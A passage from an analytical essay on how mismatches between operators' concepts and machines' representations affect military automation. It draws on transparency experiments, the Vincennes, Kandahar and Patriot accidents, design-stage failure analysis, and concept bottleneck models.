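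In one experiment in the review, transparency improved situation awareness scores when researchers paused the simulation and asked participants questions about it, but made no difference when participants rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. Ontology trials that rely on interviews may have the same problem, since a soldier who says she understands the terms may only feel confident.

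### More accurate, but more dependent

Later experiments strengthened the case for transparency but also exposed a weakness. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that people with a more transparent display made correct decisions faster and accepted good advice more often, but were no better at rejecting bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability, but that stating how confident the automation was didn't make people more accurate.

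*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported a null result. In each of 150 missions, 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover them. A program called the Recommender gave the right advice 80 per cent of the time. The less transparent display showed how much weight the program gave to each factor. The more transparent one also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so a careful student could spot an error such as a missing symbol for rain.

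The fuller display made the students faster but no more accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues also let them choose between the displays for some missions, hoping that people who asked for information would use it more carefully. This didn't help either. But when the researchers pooled this work with their earlier experiments on the same kind of task, more transparency still improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. It is therefore still reasonable to expect some benefit, though the null result suggests it may be smaller or less reliable.

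The greater worry is dependence. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, from 2025, cites a meta-analysis in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence can coexist with better average results, as these invented figures for 100 missions with an 80 per cent reliable adviser show:

| | Less information | More information |
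| --- | --- | --- |
| Good advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Bad advice rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 82 |
| Bad plans carried out | 8 | 14 |

Accuracy rises from 76 to 82 per cent, but nearly twice as many bad plans go ahead. If rejecting a good plan causes a ten-minute delay and accepting a bad one sends a munition into a village, a commander should prefer the outcome with the lower accuracy. Any trial of an ontology should therefore count rejected good plans and accepted bad plans separately.

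These experiments are good evidence for giving operators reasons and predictions. They are much weaker evidence for a shared vocabulary, because the researchers taught every participant the same terms before the test. In the Recommender task, for example, the instructions defined "discoverability". An operator with her own idea of discoverability, formed over years of hiding vehicles from enemies, might have disagreed with the program for reasons that no display of its arithmetic would reveal.

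*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing the choice of concepts. It compared two displays for supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones, which had to choose the best of several sites. One display showed every drone, and the other showed each group as an abstract symbol. The symbols led to better team performance and smaller differences between operators with different abilities. Ontology designers face a similar choice when they decide whether an operator's basic term should be "drone" or "group". But the two displays also looked different, so we can't tell how much the concept contributed to the result. In earlier work that Roundtree and colleagues review, abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when operators had to steer a group towards or away from a place.

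### Measuring a model that two sides share

A more direct approach would be to measure whether the operator and the machine have the same model of the task, with and without the ontology. Research on human teams has linked similar mental models to better performance. According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), researchers still lack an effective way to measure how similar a person's model is to a machine's.

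Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe a mental model directly. The review uses the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's distinction between the system itself, the engineer's model of it, the user's mental model, and the researcher's model of the user's mental model. A test produces only the last of these, which researchers build by watching people work, interviewing them, giving them questionnaires, recording their eye movements, or having them sort cards and draw maps of how concepts relate.

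Concept maps look ideal for this purpose because an ontology is already a set of linked terms. Suppose the platoon leader links Aldra to civilians, orchards and the no-fly rule, and the bridge to the convoy. The ontology links Aldra to the no-fly rule and a map boundary, and the bridge to the convoy. A simple score divides the links they share by all the links that either one contains:

2 shared links / 5 different links = 0.4

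Suppose the researcher had given her cards for only four terms: Aldra, the no-fly rule, the bridge and the convoy. She would make the same two links as the ontology and score a perfect 1, but the orchards would never come up. The review calls this a central difficulty, since researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. But adding a card for the orchards may prompt her to think about them when she otherwise wouldn't have, which would change the model the researcher is trying to measure.

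Even a fair score of 1 would show only that the platoon leader's concept map agrees with the ontology, which documents the system and is, in Norman's terms, the engineer's model. The planner and its cost map determine where UAV 3 flies, and they may differ from the ontology. For example, they may use a different boundary for Aldra or treat the no-fly rule as a penalty rather than a prohibition.

Predictions avoid some of this. A researcher can ask her where UAV 3 will go and compare her answer with its actual flight, without putting her thoughts and its software into a common format. But she may be right for the wrong reason. She might predict that the drone will go around Aldra because she banned it from flying above the village, when it actually takes the detour because that route happens to be efficient that morning. The researcher has to choose cases in which the two explanations lead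 to different predictions, such as a morning when other aircraft have closed the northern route. Stress, fatigue and a heavy workload can also affect her answers, so one wrong prediction doesn't prove that her model is wrong.

### When a familiar word hides a difference

Barnes and colleagues warn that a machine's model of the world may not match the operator's mental model, so that it misinterprets her commands. She can also misinterpret its reports. If the planner puts a small penalty on the squares with houses in them, an engineer might label this state "avoiding Aldra". The platoon leader would reasonably take that to mean that UAV 3 will stay away from the whole village, including the orchards. If the label had been "penalty on polygon 14", she would probably have asked what it meant.

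An experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps an operator guide a convoy, shows how a plausible message can mislead. One group of participants saw only the agent's recommendation to change route. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third group saw the reason and a time, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The time was the age of the report, but someone in a hurry could easily think the fog would last an hour or was an hour away.

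According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, seeing only the agent's reason made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. Participants who were also shown the time performed about as well as those shown no reason, but reported more trust in the agent than those shown only the reason. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the effect depended more on how prone to complacency they were.

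This is only an analogy for concept mismatch, because the trouble came from an ambiguous number, not a shared word with two definitions. But it shows that people can trust a message more while using it less well. Mismatched concepts could be harder to catch than the Recommender's errors, which left a visible trace such as a missing symbol. With "avoiding Aldra", nothing on the screen is missing or inconsistent.

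Letting the operator click on "Aldra" to read the definition may not solve this problem. When the students in the Recommender study could choose how much information to see, they asked for more on only 41 per cent of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. A familiar word is unlikely to seem difficult, so if soldiers behave like these students, they will look up the terms they don't recognise but not "village", even when a mistake could be very serious.

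Familiar words are useful because operators can learn them quickly, as the firefighters in Rozenburg did in 20 minutes, and because they spare a platoon leader from memorising polygon numbers. But they can mislead operators if designers never check whether the machine behaves as the words suggest. An ontology can reduce this danger if soldiers and engineers use it to find and settle mismatches between a word and the machine's behaviour, but it can increase the danger if unchecked labels become official by being included in it.

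### The same drone with different words

An experiment could find out which of these happens by keeping the machine and the display fixed and changing only the vocabulary. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) used a similar strategy for another pair of factors that researchers had usually combined. It varied the amount of information on the screen separately from whether the program recommended a vehicle.

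Suppose UAV 3's planner adds a penalty of 30 seconds to any route over Aldra's houses and none to a route over the orchards. Every participant sees the same map, the same flying times for the available routes, and a status line in the same place. Only the words in that line differ:

| Group | Status line |
| --- | --- |
| Software labels | Penalised: polygon 14 |
| Familiar words | Avoiding: Aldra |
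| Shared ontology | Discouraged: Aldra houses |

Soldiers and engineers would agree beforehand on the terms for the last group, and testers would check those terms against the planner's behaviour. All groups would get equal training time and a glossary with the same facts, including the size of the penalty and that it doesn't cover the orchards. Otherwise the ontology group might do better simply because it knew more.

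Each participant then handles 40 missions. In 30 of them, the drone stays clear of both houses and orchards. In the other ten, it crosses one of them because the detour is too long. Before each flight, the participant predicts whether the drone will cross certain marked points, states how confident she is, and approves the flight or stops it. The planned route stays hidden until she has answered. The researchers separately count good flights stopped and bad flights approved, and record decision time and workload.

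A few missions should end with a version of the backbrief. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, describe how commanders use backbriefs alongside confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In this version, the participant would explain what she expects the drone to do and why. Scorers who don't know her group would compare her explanation with the planner's log. The comparison could identify participants who predict the right route for the wrong reason.

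The comparison between the last two groups matters most. If the ontology group stops more of the bad flights without stopping more good ones, agreeing on the terms has helped. If the two groups do equally well, and both do better than the group with software labels, the benefit comes from using ordinary words, which takes much less work than building an ontology. If the familiar-words group is the most confident and approves the most bad flights, familiar words have given people a false sense of understanding.

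The researchers should also include some missions in which the semantic anchor is faulty, so that the penalty applies to the wrong squares and all three status lines are false. A note elsewhere on the screen would reveal the fault. If the ontology group misses the fault more often than the other groups, the official definitions have made people less watchful.

One practical problem is that nobody can unlearn a vocabulary. A participant who has found out that polygon 14 covers only the houses will remember this when the label changes to "Aldra", so each person can take part in only one group. This makes the experiment large. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations when everyone tried both displays. With separate groups and an effect of the same size, the usual approximation gives:

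n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 1.645)² / 0.43² ≈ 141 people per group

An experiment with three groups would require about 420 soldiers, more than twice the largest sample in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. With 50 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a smaller benefit.

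## How have differences between human and machine concepts caused failures?

An accident inquiry can sometimes establish what people took a word or number to mean and what it represented in the machine. A concept mismatch occurs when the operator's term and the machine's representation refer to different things or justify different actions.

Three military accidents illustrate different forms of mismatch. They involved a warship in 1988, a satellite navigation receiver in 2001 and an air defence battery in 2003. None of these systems used a formal ontology, so the accidents are evidence that mismatches are dangerous, but not that an ontology would have removed the danger.

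### Iran Air 655 and the gate that stayed behind

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

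The misidentification began with a code from a transponder, a radio that replies to electronic queries. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760, but the ship's identification supervisor saw the reply "Mode II-1100" on his console. The crew had intelligence linking this code to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

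The supervisor had "hooked" the airliner by selecting its symbol on his screen, and he assumed the code was its reply. But the console displayed replies from a gate, a region of space that he had to move by hand. He left the airliner hooked for almost 90 seconds as it flew towards the ship, while the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds.

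Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent it, but the console clearly gave the supervisor a code from a fixed place when he wanted the code of a moving aircraft.

The equipment worked as its designers intended. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into a mode in which the gate follows the hooked aircraft, which would make the machine behave as the operator expected.

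An operator then tagged the airliner's symbol "F-14" on one of the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he endorsed the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the ship's combat system, as able to identify aircraft types. The tag was a person's conclusion, but it appeared beside a symbol whose position and course came from radar.

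### Why did the crew report a dive?

Captain William Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, decided to fire after hearing that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed. One possible cause of that report is a reused track number. A combat system gives each radar contact a track number so that people and ships can refer to it, and the inquiry's timeline shows that the number 4474 came to refer to a different contact within a few minutes.

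| Greenwich time | What track number 4474 referred to |
| --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Flight 655, which was 47 nautical miles from the ship |
| 06:52 | An aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots |
| 40 seconds later | Nothing, because the system had dropped the number |

By then Flight 655's track number had changed to 4131. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. Cox says that the answer was correct, but that 4474 was now assigned to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier.

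Fogarty's report rejects the idea of a track crossover, on the grounds that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link between ships. But the number in question is 4474, and the report's own timeline confirms that it referred to two aircraft at different times. The timeline doesn't confirm that Rogers asked about 4474, or that the distant aircraft was descending.

The remembered speeds support Cox's account. Two crew members recalled about 445 or 450 knots, which is close to the distant aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 385. Some also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traces one such memory to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile strike, as it fell towards the sea, but he doesn't mention speed in that explanation.

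The timing fits less well. If we take the inquiry's times at face value, the system had dropped 4474 by about 06:53:45, which is also when Crowe says the correct altitude reports to Rogers ended. The old number could explain an earlier wrong answer, but it can't easily explain why a petty officer kept calling out falling altitudes afterwards.

Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), compared the recorded data with what witnesses remembered. She agreed with Rogers about the track number and the presence of another aircraft, and thought stress mattered less than the inquiry had suggested. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, calls the swapped numbers one possible explanation. Both studies used unclassified material, and the public version of the inquiry has many deletions. The change of number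 is well documented, but its role in the decision to fire is still disputed.

Fogarty offers a different explanation, which also involves a number that people misunderstood. The petty officer may have called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two on his own display. Here are some of the values that the ship recorded:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) |
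| --- | --- |
| 16 | 11,230 |
| 14 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 |
| 10 | 12,950 |

Anyone who heard "fourteen, twelve, ten" and assumed thousands of feet would have concluded that the aircraft was diving.

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Conditions in the ship's control room made this more likely. A gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim another threw books and loose equipment to the floor. The voice circuit was crowded, and the large screens couldn't show altitude. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

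Senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a dive mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at the correct altitude could still have attacked.

Fogarty also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. This suggests that the machine's concepts were not the only cause, because people passed much of the false information to each other by voice.

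A nearby frigate, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, point out that two agents in the same situation can categorise it differently and so act differently. The two ships shared a track number, but this did not reveal that their captains disagreed about what it referred to.

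In response to the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that show critical information about approaching targets and would give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### How a reasoner could merge two aircraft

A shared ontology could have exposed the reused track number, but a careless one would have hidden it. Suppose an engineer states that each track number designates only one aircraft, and the system then records two facts:

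designates(TN4474, Flight655)

designates(TN4474, NavyJet)

In OWL, two names may refer to the same thing unless somebody states otherwise. The reasoner therefore infers that "Flight655" and "NavyJet" name a single aircraft, rather than reporting the contradiction most people would expect. If another statement describes the Navy jet as a descending military aircraft, the reasoner will infer that Flight 655 is one too.

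To prevent this, the engineer has to state that the two aircraft are different and record when each one had the number. Software could then answer a question about 4474 with a warning that the number had recently been reassigned. A rule against reusing a number within an hour would be simpler and wouldn't need an ontology.

An ontology that required a recorded source for every transponder code could have helped. The console might then have displayed "reply from the Bandar Abbas gate" instead of a bare code. But an engineer who shared the supervisor's assumption would have recorded the hooked aircraft as the source. The ontology would then have contained the false statement that Flight 655 sent a military code, and nothing would have marked it as a guess.

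### A new battery in Afghanistan

In December 2001, a US air controller near Kandahar was directing air strikes in support of American special forces and their Afghan allies. The Washington Post reported in March 2002, citing a defence official, that the controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber. The battery then died, and when he replaced it, the receiver restarted showing its own position. He read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

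The satellite-guided bomb went where the coordinates sent it. It killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies, and wounded many others.

After the restart, the receiver displayed its own position instead of the target's, but the display looked the same, and the controller took the coordinates to be the target's. Both positions were valid coordinates in the same format, so the bomber's crew could not have detected the error from the numbers alone.

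By the same account, the controller had already calculated the position in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet, and had to calculate it again in decimal degrees for the B-52 while the bomber was on its way. Because the battery story reached the public through an unnamed official, it is weaker evidence than the findings of the Vincennes inquiry, which rest on recorded data and testimony.

An ontology could distinguish "target position" from "own position" and require every set of coordinates to carry one of those labels. It could also support a check like this:

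distance(target, nearest friendly position) > safe distance

If the coordinates are the receiver's own, the distance is zero and the check rejects the request. The check works only if software on the ground or in the aircraft has the positions of friendly troops. The receiver's label must also be sent with the coordinates, but a controller who reads them aloud passes on only the numbers.

Without the distance check, the same ontology could hide the error. If somebody copies the receiver's own coordinates into a box marked "target position" on the request form, the software will store them as a target position, and every later user will see them under the official term. The distance check would catch the mistake because it compares the coordinates with other information about the world.

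### What the Patriot counted as a missile

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry the following year.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions such as the battery's own. The soldiers took this label to mean that a missile was coming to destroy their radar, but it meant only that a track matched certain criteria for how such a missile flies. The Tornado matched them as it descended towards its base. The board found the criteria very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. It thought the Army should have based them on the known threat from Iraq.

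Other failures left the soldiers with little evidence to check the label against. The battery received no friendly reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which the board thought had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal communications with other units, which could have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with less attention to false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide. The cause of the missing reply is the least certain part of this account, because the board could only infer it.

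A broad definition becomes especially misleading when the thing it describes is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery tracks one missile and 1,000 friendly aircraft. Its software labels the missile correctly and mislabels only 1 per cent of the aircraft. That gives:

1 real missile / (1 real missile + 10 mislabelled aircraft) ≈ 9 per cent

So the label "missile" would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, although the software classifies 99 per cent of aircraft correctly. An operator who hears only the 99 per cent figure will trust the label far too much.

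Written as an ontology, the software's rule would be roughly:

FitsMissileProfile ⊑ AntiRadiationMissile

(Anything that fits the profile is an anti-radiation missile.)

If the class definition is written down, a Tornado pilot could read it and object that her aircraft fits the same profile whenever she returns to base. A good competency question for the reviewers would be "which friendly aircraft can fit this profile?" They might then replace the class with "possible anti-radiation missile" and require other evidence before anyone removes "possible".

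If nobody objected to classifying the Tornado as a missile, a reasoner would make the error look better supported. Given the sensible axiom that no missile is a friendly aircraft, it would derive that the Tornado isn't friendly. The missing reply wouldn't contradict this, and software that treats missing facts as false would count it as further support. The ontology would then contain two false conclusions about the Tornado, both of which follow logically from its axioms.

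### Scale, time and vague words

An operator and a machine can also refer to the right thing but describe it at different scales. In an invented example, a drone's map divides the ground into squares with sides of 50 metres, and a square counts as part of a village only if buildings cover at least half of it. Aldra's clinic stands alone in a field and covers 300 square metres:

300 / (50 × 50) = 12 per cent

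The drone's map marks the clinic as open ground, but the platoon leader knows that patients are inside. An ontology that makes the clinic part of the village will expose this conflict only if software compares the ontology with the map. If the drone's planner uses only the map, it will treat the clinic as open ground even though the ontology describes it as protected.

Something similar happened on the Vincennes. The airliner's corridor was 20 nautical miles wide, but the large screen in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air threats showed it as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the true centreline, well inside the corridor. Rogers considered this unusual, because in his experience airliners stayed on the centreline. The US Department of Defense inquiry doesn't blame the line on the screen, so the line may only have reinforced this belief. Drawing the corridor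 at its full width would have helped more than a written definition, because nobody had time to read one.

Mismatches of time occur when an operator reads a machine's record of the past as a description of the present. Suppose UAV 3 searches a bridge at 05:40, finds nobody and sets the bridge's status to "clear". At 06:00 the platoon leader sees "clear" and sends her patrol across. She takes the word to mean that the bridge is clear now, but in the drone's software it means only that the last search found nobody. An ontology that treats "clear" as a permanent property of the bridge will preserve this mismatch. An ontology can instead require every status to have a time and an expiry, which would turn "clear" into "clear at 05:40".

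The timetable on the Vincennes caused a related problem. Flight 655 was due to leave at 09:50 Bandar Abbas time but took off at 10:17. Cox writes that a sailor who checked the timetable found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the aircraft was late and the time zones differed. The timetable gave scheduled departures, but the sailor needed to know which aircraft had just left. An ontology could distinguish scheduled from actual departures, but someone would still have had to tell the ship about the delay.

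Vague words cause trouble because software needs an exact threshold, even for words people use without one. Suppose the platoon leader asks for a warning if "a crowd" gathers at the bridge, and an engineer defines a crowd as five or more people. Four people are standing there, and the camera sometimes counts a signpost as a fifth, so the warning comes and goes every few seconds although nothing on the bridge has changed. She switches the warning off and then misses a crowd that gathers later.

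Engineers can keep the warning from switching on and off repeatedly by using two thresholds, such as starting it at seven people and ending it at three. Whether seven people are a crowd is still a matter of judgement. An ontology can at least show the operator the threshold, so she can object to it before the mission. But if it defines "crowd" as "five or more people" and the screen shows only the word, she may think the software has judged the gathering dangerous.

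### "Trust" and "ethics" as engineering terms

A system's designers can also use the same word to mean different things without noticing. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that this is common with words borrowed from human relationships. An engineer may use "trust" to mean something engineers can build and measure, while a social scientist uses it to mean a relationship between people. Greenberg and Marble pair each borrowed word with a narrower concept that suits machines: trust with reliability, ethics with governance, and autonomy with automation.

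In their view, vulnerability gets lost when the concept of trust is carried over from people to machines. Trusting a teammate means being open to harm if the teammate fails. Engineers often replace this with risk or uncertainty, which they can express as probabilities. But the harm falls on a particular person, while the machine has nothing to lose. That harm can include worry and disappointment even when the machine completes its task.

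In a hypothetical contract, a drone must be "trustworthy", which the engineers define as a 98 per cent success rate in finding people. The platoon leader takes this to mean that she can send her patrol past a wood the drone has searched. But her decision also depends on who the drone misses, what would happen to her soldiers as a result, and whether the drone would report that it couldn't see through the trees. The engineers can meet their target without telling her any of these things.

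People can also mean different things by "ethical". An engineer might call a drone ethical because it never breaks a listed constraint, while a lawyer or chaplain would want to know who wrote the list and who is responsible for what it omits. The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control project uses the word for constraints that software can check, though its researchers insist that people remain responsible.

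Greenberg and Marble see three ways to use such a word, all with drawbacks. Its thin, technical sense leaves out most of what it means between people, while its full sense gives people false expectations of the machine. The most common practice is to use something in between, which makes the word mean different things in different projects. They describe design meetings whose participants find out only afterwards, or never, that a definition doesn't match what the machine can do.

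The Semantic Mapping Pipeline is a preliminary method for measuring how a term's meaning varies between papers and disciplines. It gathers papers that use the term, tags the sense in which each paper uses it, and maps which terms occur together and in which disciplines. The accompanying discussion of trust and ethics is mainly qualitative. The argument that these differences in meaning cause accidents is plausible, but the work doesn't establish how often they do.

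In an experiment cited by the article, Walliser and colleagues told participants to treat their partner either as a teammate or as a tool. Those told to treat it as a teammate sent more messages about the task, whether the partner was a person or an autonomous system. But participants sent acknowledgements only to people. A machine that waits for an acknowledgement before treating something as common ground may therefore never receive one, even from an operator who calls it a teammate.

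Humr and colleagues take the stronger position that today's autonomous systems can't develop shared awareness with people at all, partly because they can't reason about what might have happened and have no feedback that works like pain or pleasure. Their argument is conceptual, and some of its claims about machines may soon be out of date. It also matters less to the accidents above than it seems, because the gate on the Vincennes, for example, didn't need awareness to follow an aircraft.

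A shared ontology is most useful for borrowed words such as "trust" if it splits them into separately defined terms. It could define "measured reliability" as a success rate under stated conditions and "operator reliance" as what a person does with the machine's output. A contract could then specify the measured reliability required, and a trial could measure operator reliance. Greenberg and Marble mention adding qualifiers to familiar words as one possible remedy. An ontology that gave a single "trust" property a value of 0.98 would hide the disagreement, because both sides could quote the number while meaning different things by "trust".

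### Tracing a mismatch before anyone builds the system

Inquiries find mismatches between human and machine concepts after people have died. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for failures between people and autonomous systems at the design stage. It builds on earlier work that represents the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An analyst considers how each exchange between the two could fail.

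The analyst examines each exchange from more than one angle. One is human intent: does the person use the output as the designer meant it to be used, or does the person misuse, abuse or ignore it? Another is the machine's behaviour, which the method divides into six questions:

- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable output?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
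- Stability: how much does the output change after a small change in the input?
- Uncertainty: how does the machine handle and report confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually at the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

The flickering crowd warning is a failure of stability. The Tornado's incorrect label was a failure of accuracy and probably also of bias, because friendly aircraft descending to land would tend to trigger it.

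Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported on it in 2025 and pointed to the controller's heavy workload, which is a different problem from a concept mismatch. In the invented version, the controller cannot understand the assistant's recommendation, and may start to ignore the assistant altogether or follow its advice anyway.

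Here is how the five steps could apply to the transponder code on the Vincennes:

| Step | Result for the Vincennes |
| --- | --- |
| Draw what the person and the machine each do. | The supervisor hooks an aircraft. The console sends a query and displays the reply. |
| Find the points where they interact. | The supervisor reads the code on the console. |
| Apply the general types of failure. | He uses the output in a way its designers didn't intend. |
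| Make the failure specific. | He takes a code from the gate to be the hooked aircraft's code. |
| Trace its causes and effects. | The gate stays behind, he announces an F-14, and the tag appears on the large screen. |

The questions about the machine's behaviour would probably not have revealed this problem. The console may have received a real military code and displayed it correctly, which would make it accurate by the usual tests. The question about human intent is more likely to reveal the problem, provided the analyst knows that the gate doesn't move by itself and asks whether a busy operator will remember to move it.

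The error reinforced itself. Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, they addressed some of their warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter". The airliner's pilot had no reason to think this meant him, if he heard it at all. The crew then took his silence as further evidence of hostile intent. The ship also sent warnings to an "unidentified aircraft" on the civilian distress frequency, so the false label doesn't fully explain his silence. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor that frequency.

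Larwood and colleagues want designers to find points where they can dampen a failure before it spreads. On the Vincennes, a gate that followed the hooked aircraft would have dealt with the cause. Showing altitude on the large screen would have given Rogers a chance to notice that the supposed attacker was climbing. These safeguards would have worked at different points in the chain, which is useful because any single safeguard might fail.

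The table is much easier to fill in for an accident that investigators have already explained, so the example can't show whether analysts would find an unknown mismatch in a real system. Larwood and colleagues concentrate on identifying and classifying the interactions, and offer no fixed procedure for tracing the effects. They invite other researchers to add new angles, and an obvious one is to ask the operator and the engineer separately what each output refers to, then compare their answers. Asked which aircraft had sent this code, the supervisor could have pointed to the symbol he had hooked, but the engineer would have had to say that it depended on where the supervisor had left the gate.

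## What if the machine learned its concepts from data?

An engineer who knew the Vincennes console could have explained that it displayed replies from the gate, because people had designed the gate. Many machines now learn their categories from data. A developer gives a neural network thousands of labelled photographs, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. No one writes a rule for "vehicle" that an engineer could look up.

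The network's label is therefore not a definition. An ontology might define a military truck like this:

MilitaryTruck ≡ Truck ⊓ ∃usedBy.ArmedForce

An officer can read a written definition of "military truck" and object that it includes army ambulances. When a network learns labels such as "military truck" or "combatant", only the training examples define them. If the people who labelled the photographs marked everyone with a rifle as a combatant, the label will mean something like "resembles the people in those photographs", and it may well cover a shepherd guarding his sheep. The network may also rely on features that no operator would name, such as the texture of the ground or the length of the shadows.

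### 97 per cent in the test, 45 per cent in the village

Suppose most of the military trucks in the training photographs were green and most of the civilian ones weren't, and the network learned to tell them apart by colour alone. Real networks combine many features, but using one keeps the arithmetic simple. All the figures are invented.

| | Test photographs | Vehicles around Aldra |
| --- | --- | --- |
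| Military trucks that are green | 485 of 500 | 5 of 20 |
| Civilian trucks that are green | 15 of 500 | 40 of 80 |
| Correct labels | 970 of 1,000 (97 per cent) | 45 of 100 (45 per cent) |

Around Aldra, the enemy drives white pickups and the farmers drive green lorries. The network applies the same rule as before, but here 40 of the 45 vehicles it labels "military" are civilian.

The test did not reveal this because its photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) similarly warns that a model can score well by relying on a misleading correlation if the test data contain it too. A tester could add green farm lorries to the test, but would first have to suspect that colour matters.

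### Making the machine go through named concepts

One way to connect a network to human terms is to build the terms in. A concept bottleneck model has a narrow layer in the middle, with one unit for each concept people have chosen. It predicts the concepts from the image, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. For trucks, the concepts could be "mounted gun", "military markings" and "carrying soldiers". A semantic anchor could then attach to a single variable for each term.

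The operator can also correct the model. If the platoon leader sees that a "mounted gun" is an irrigation pipe, she changes that value from 1 to 0 and the model recalculates its answer.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly better. These are the error rates for the birds:

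| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 24.0% | 3.4% |

(The ordinary network has no concept units, so the researchers fitted a simple formula to read the concepts from its internal activity.)

Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers simulated an expert who corrected some of the wrong concepts. So models that use named concepts seem to lose little accuracy, at least in tasks where experts already agree on the right concepts.

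But a unit can give the right answers for "black wings" without representing black wings. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. A model can therefore get "black wings" right by recognising a crow from its beak, even when the wings are out of view. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) examined which parts of the input affected each concept and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

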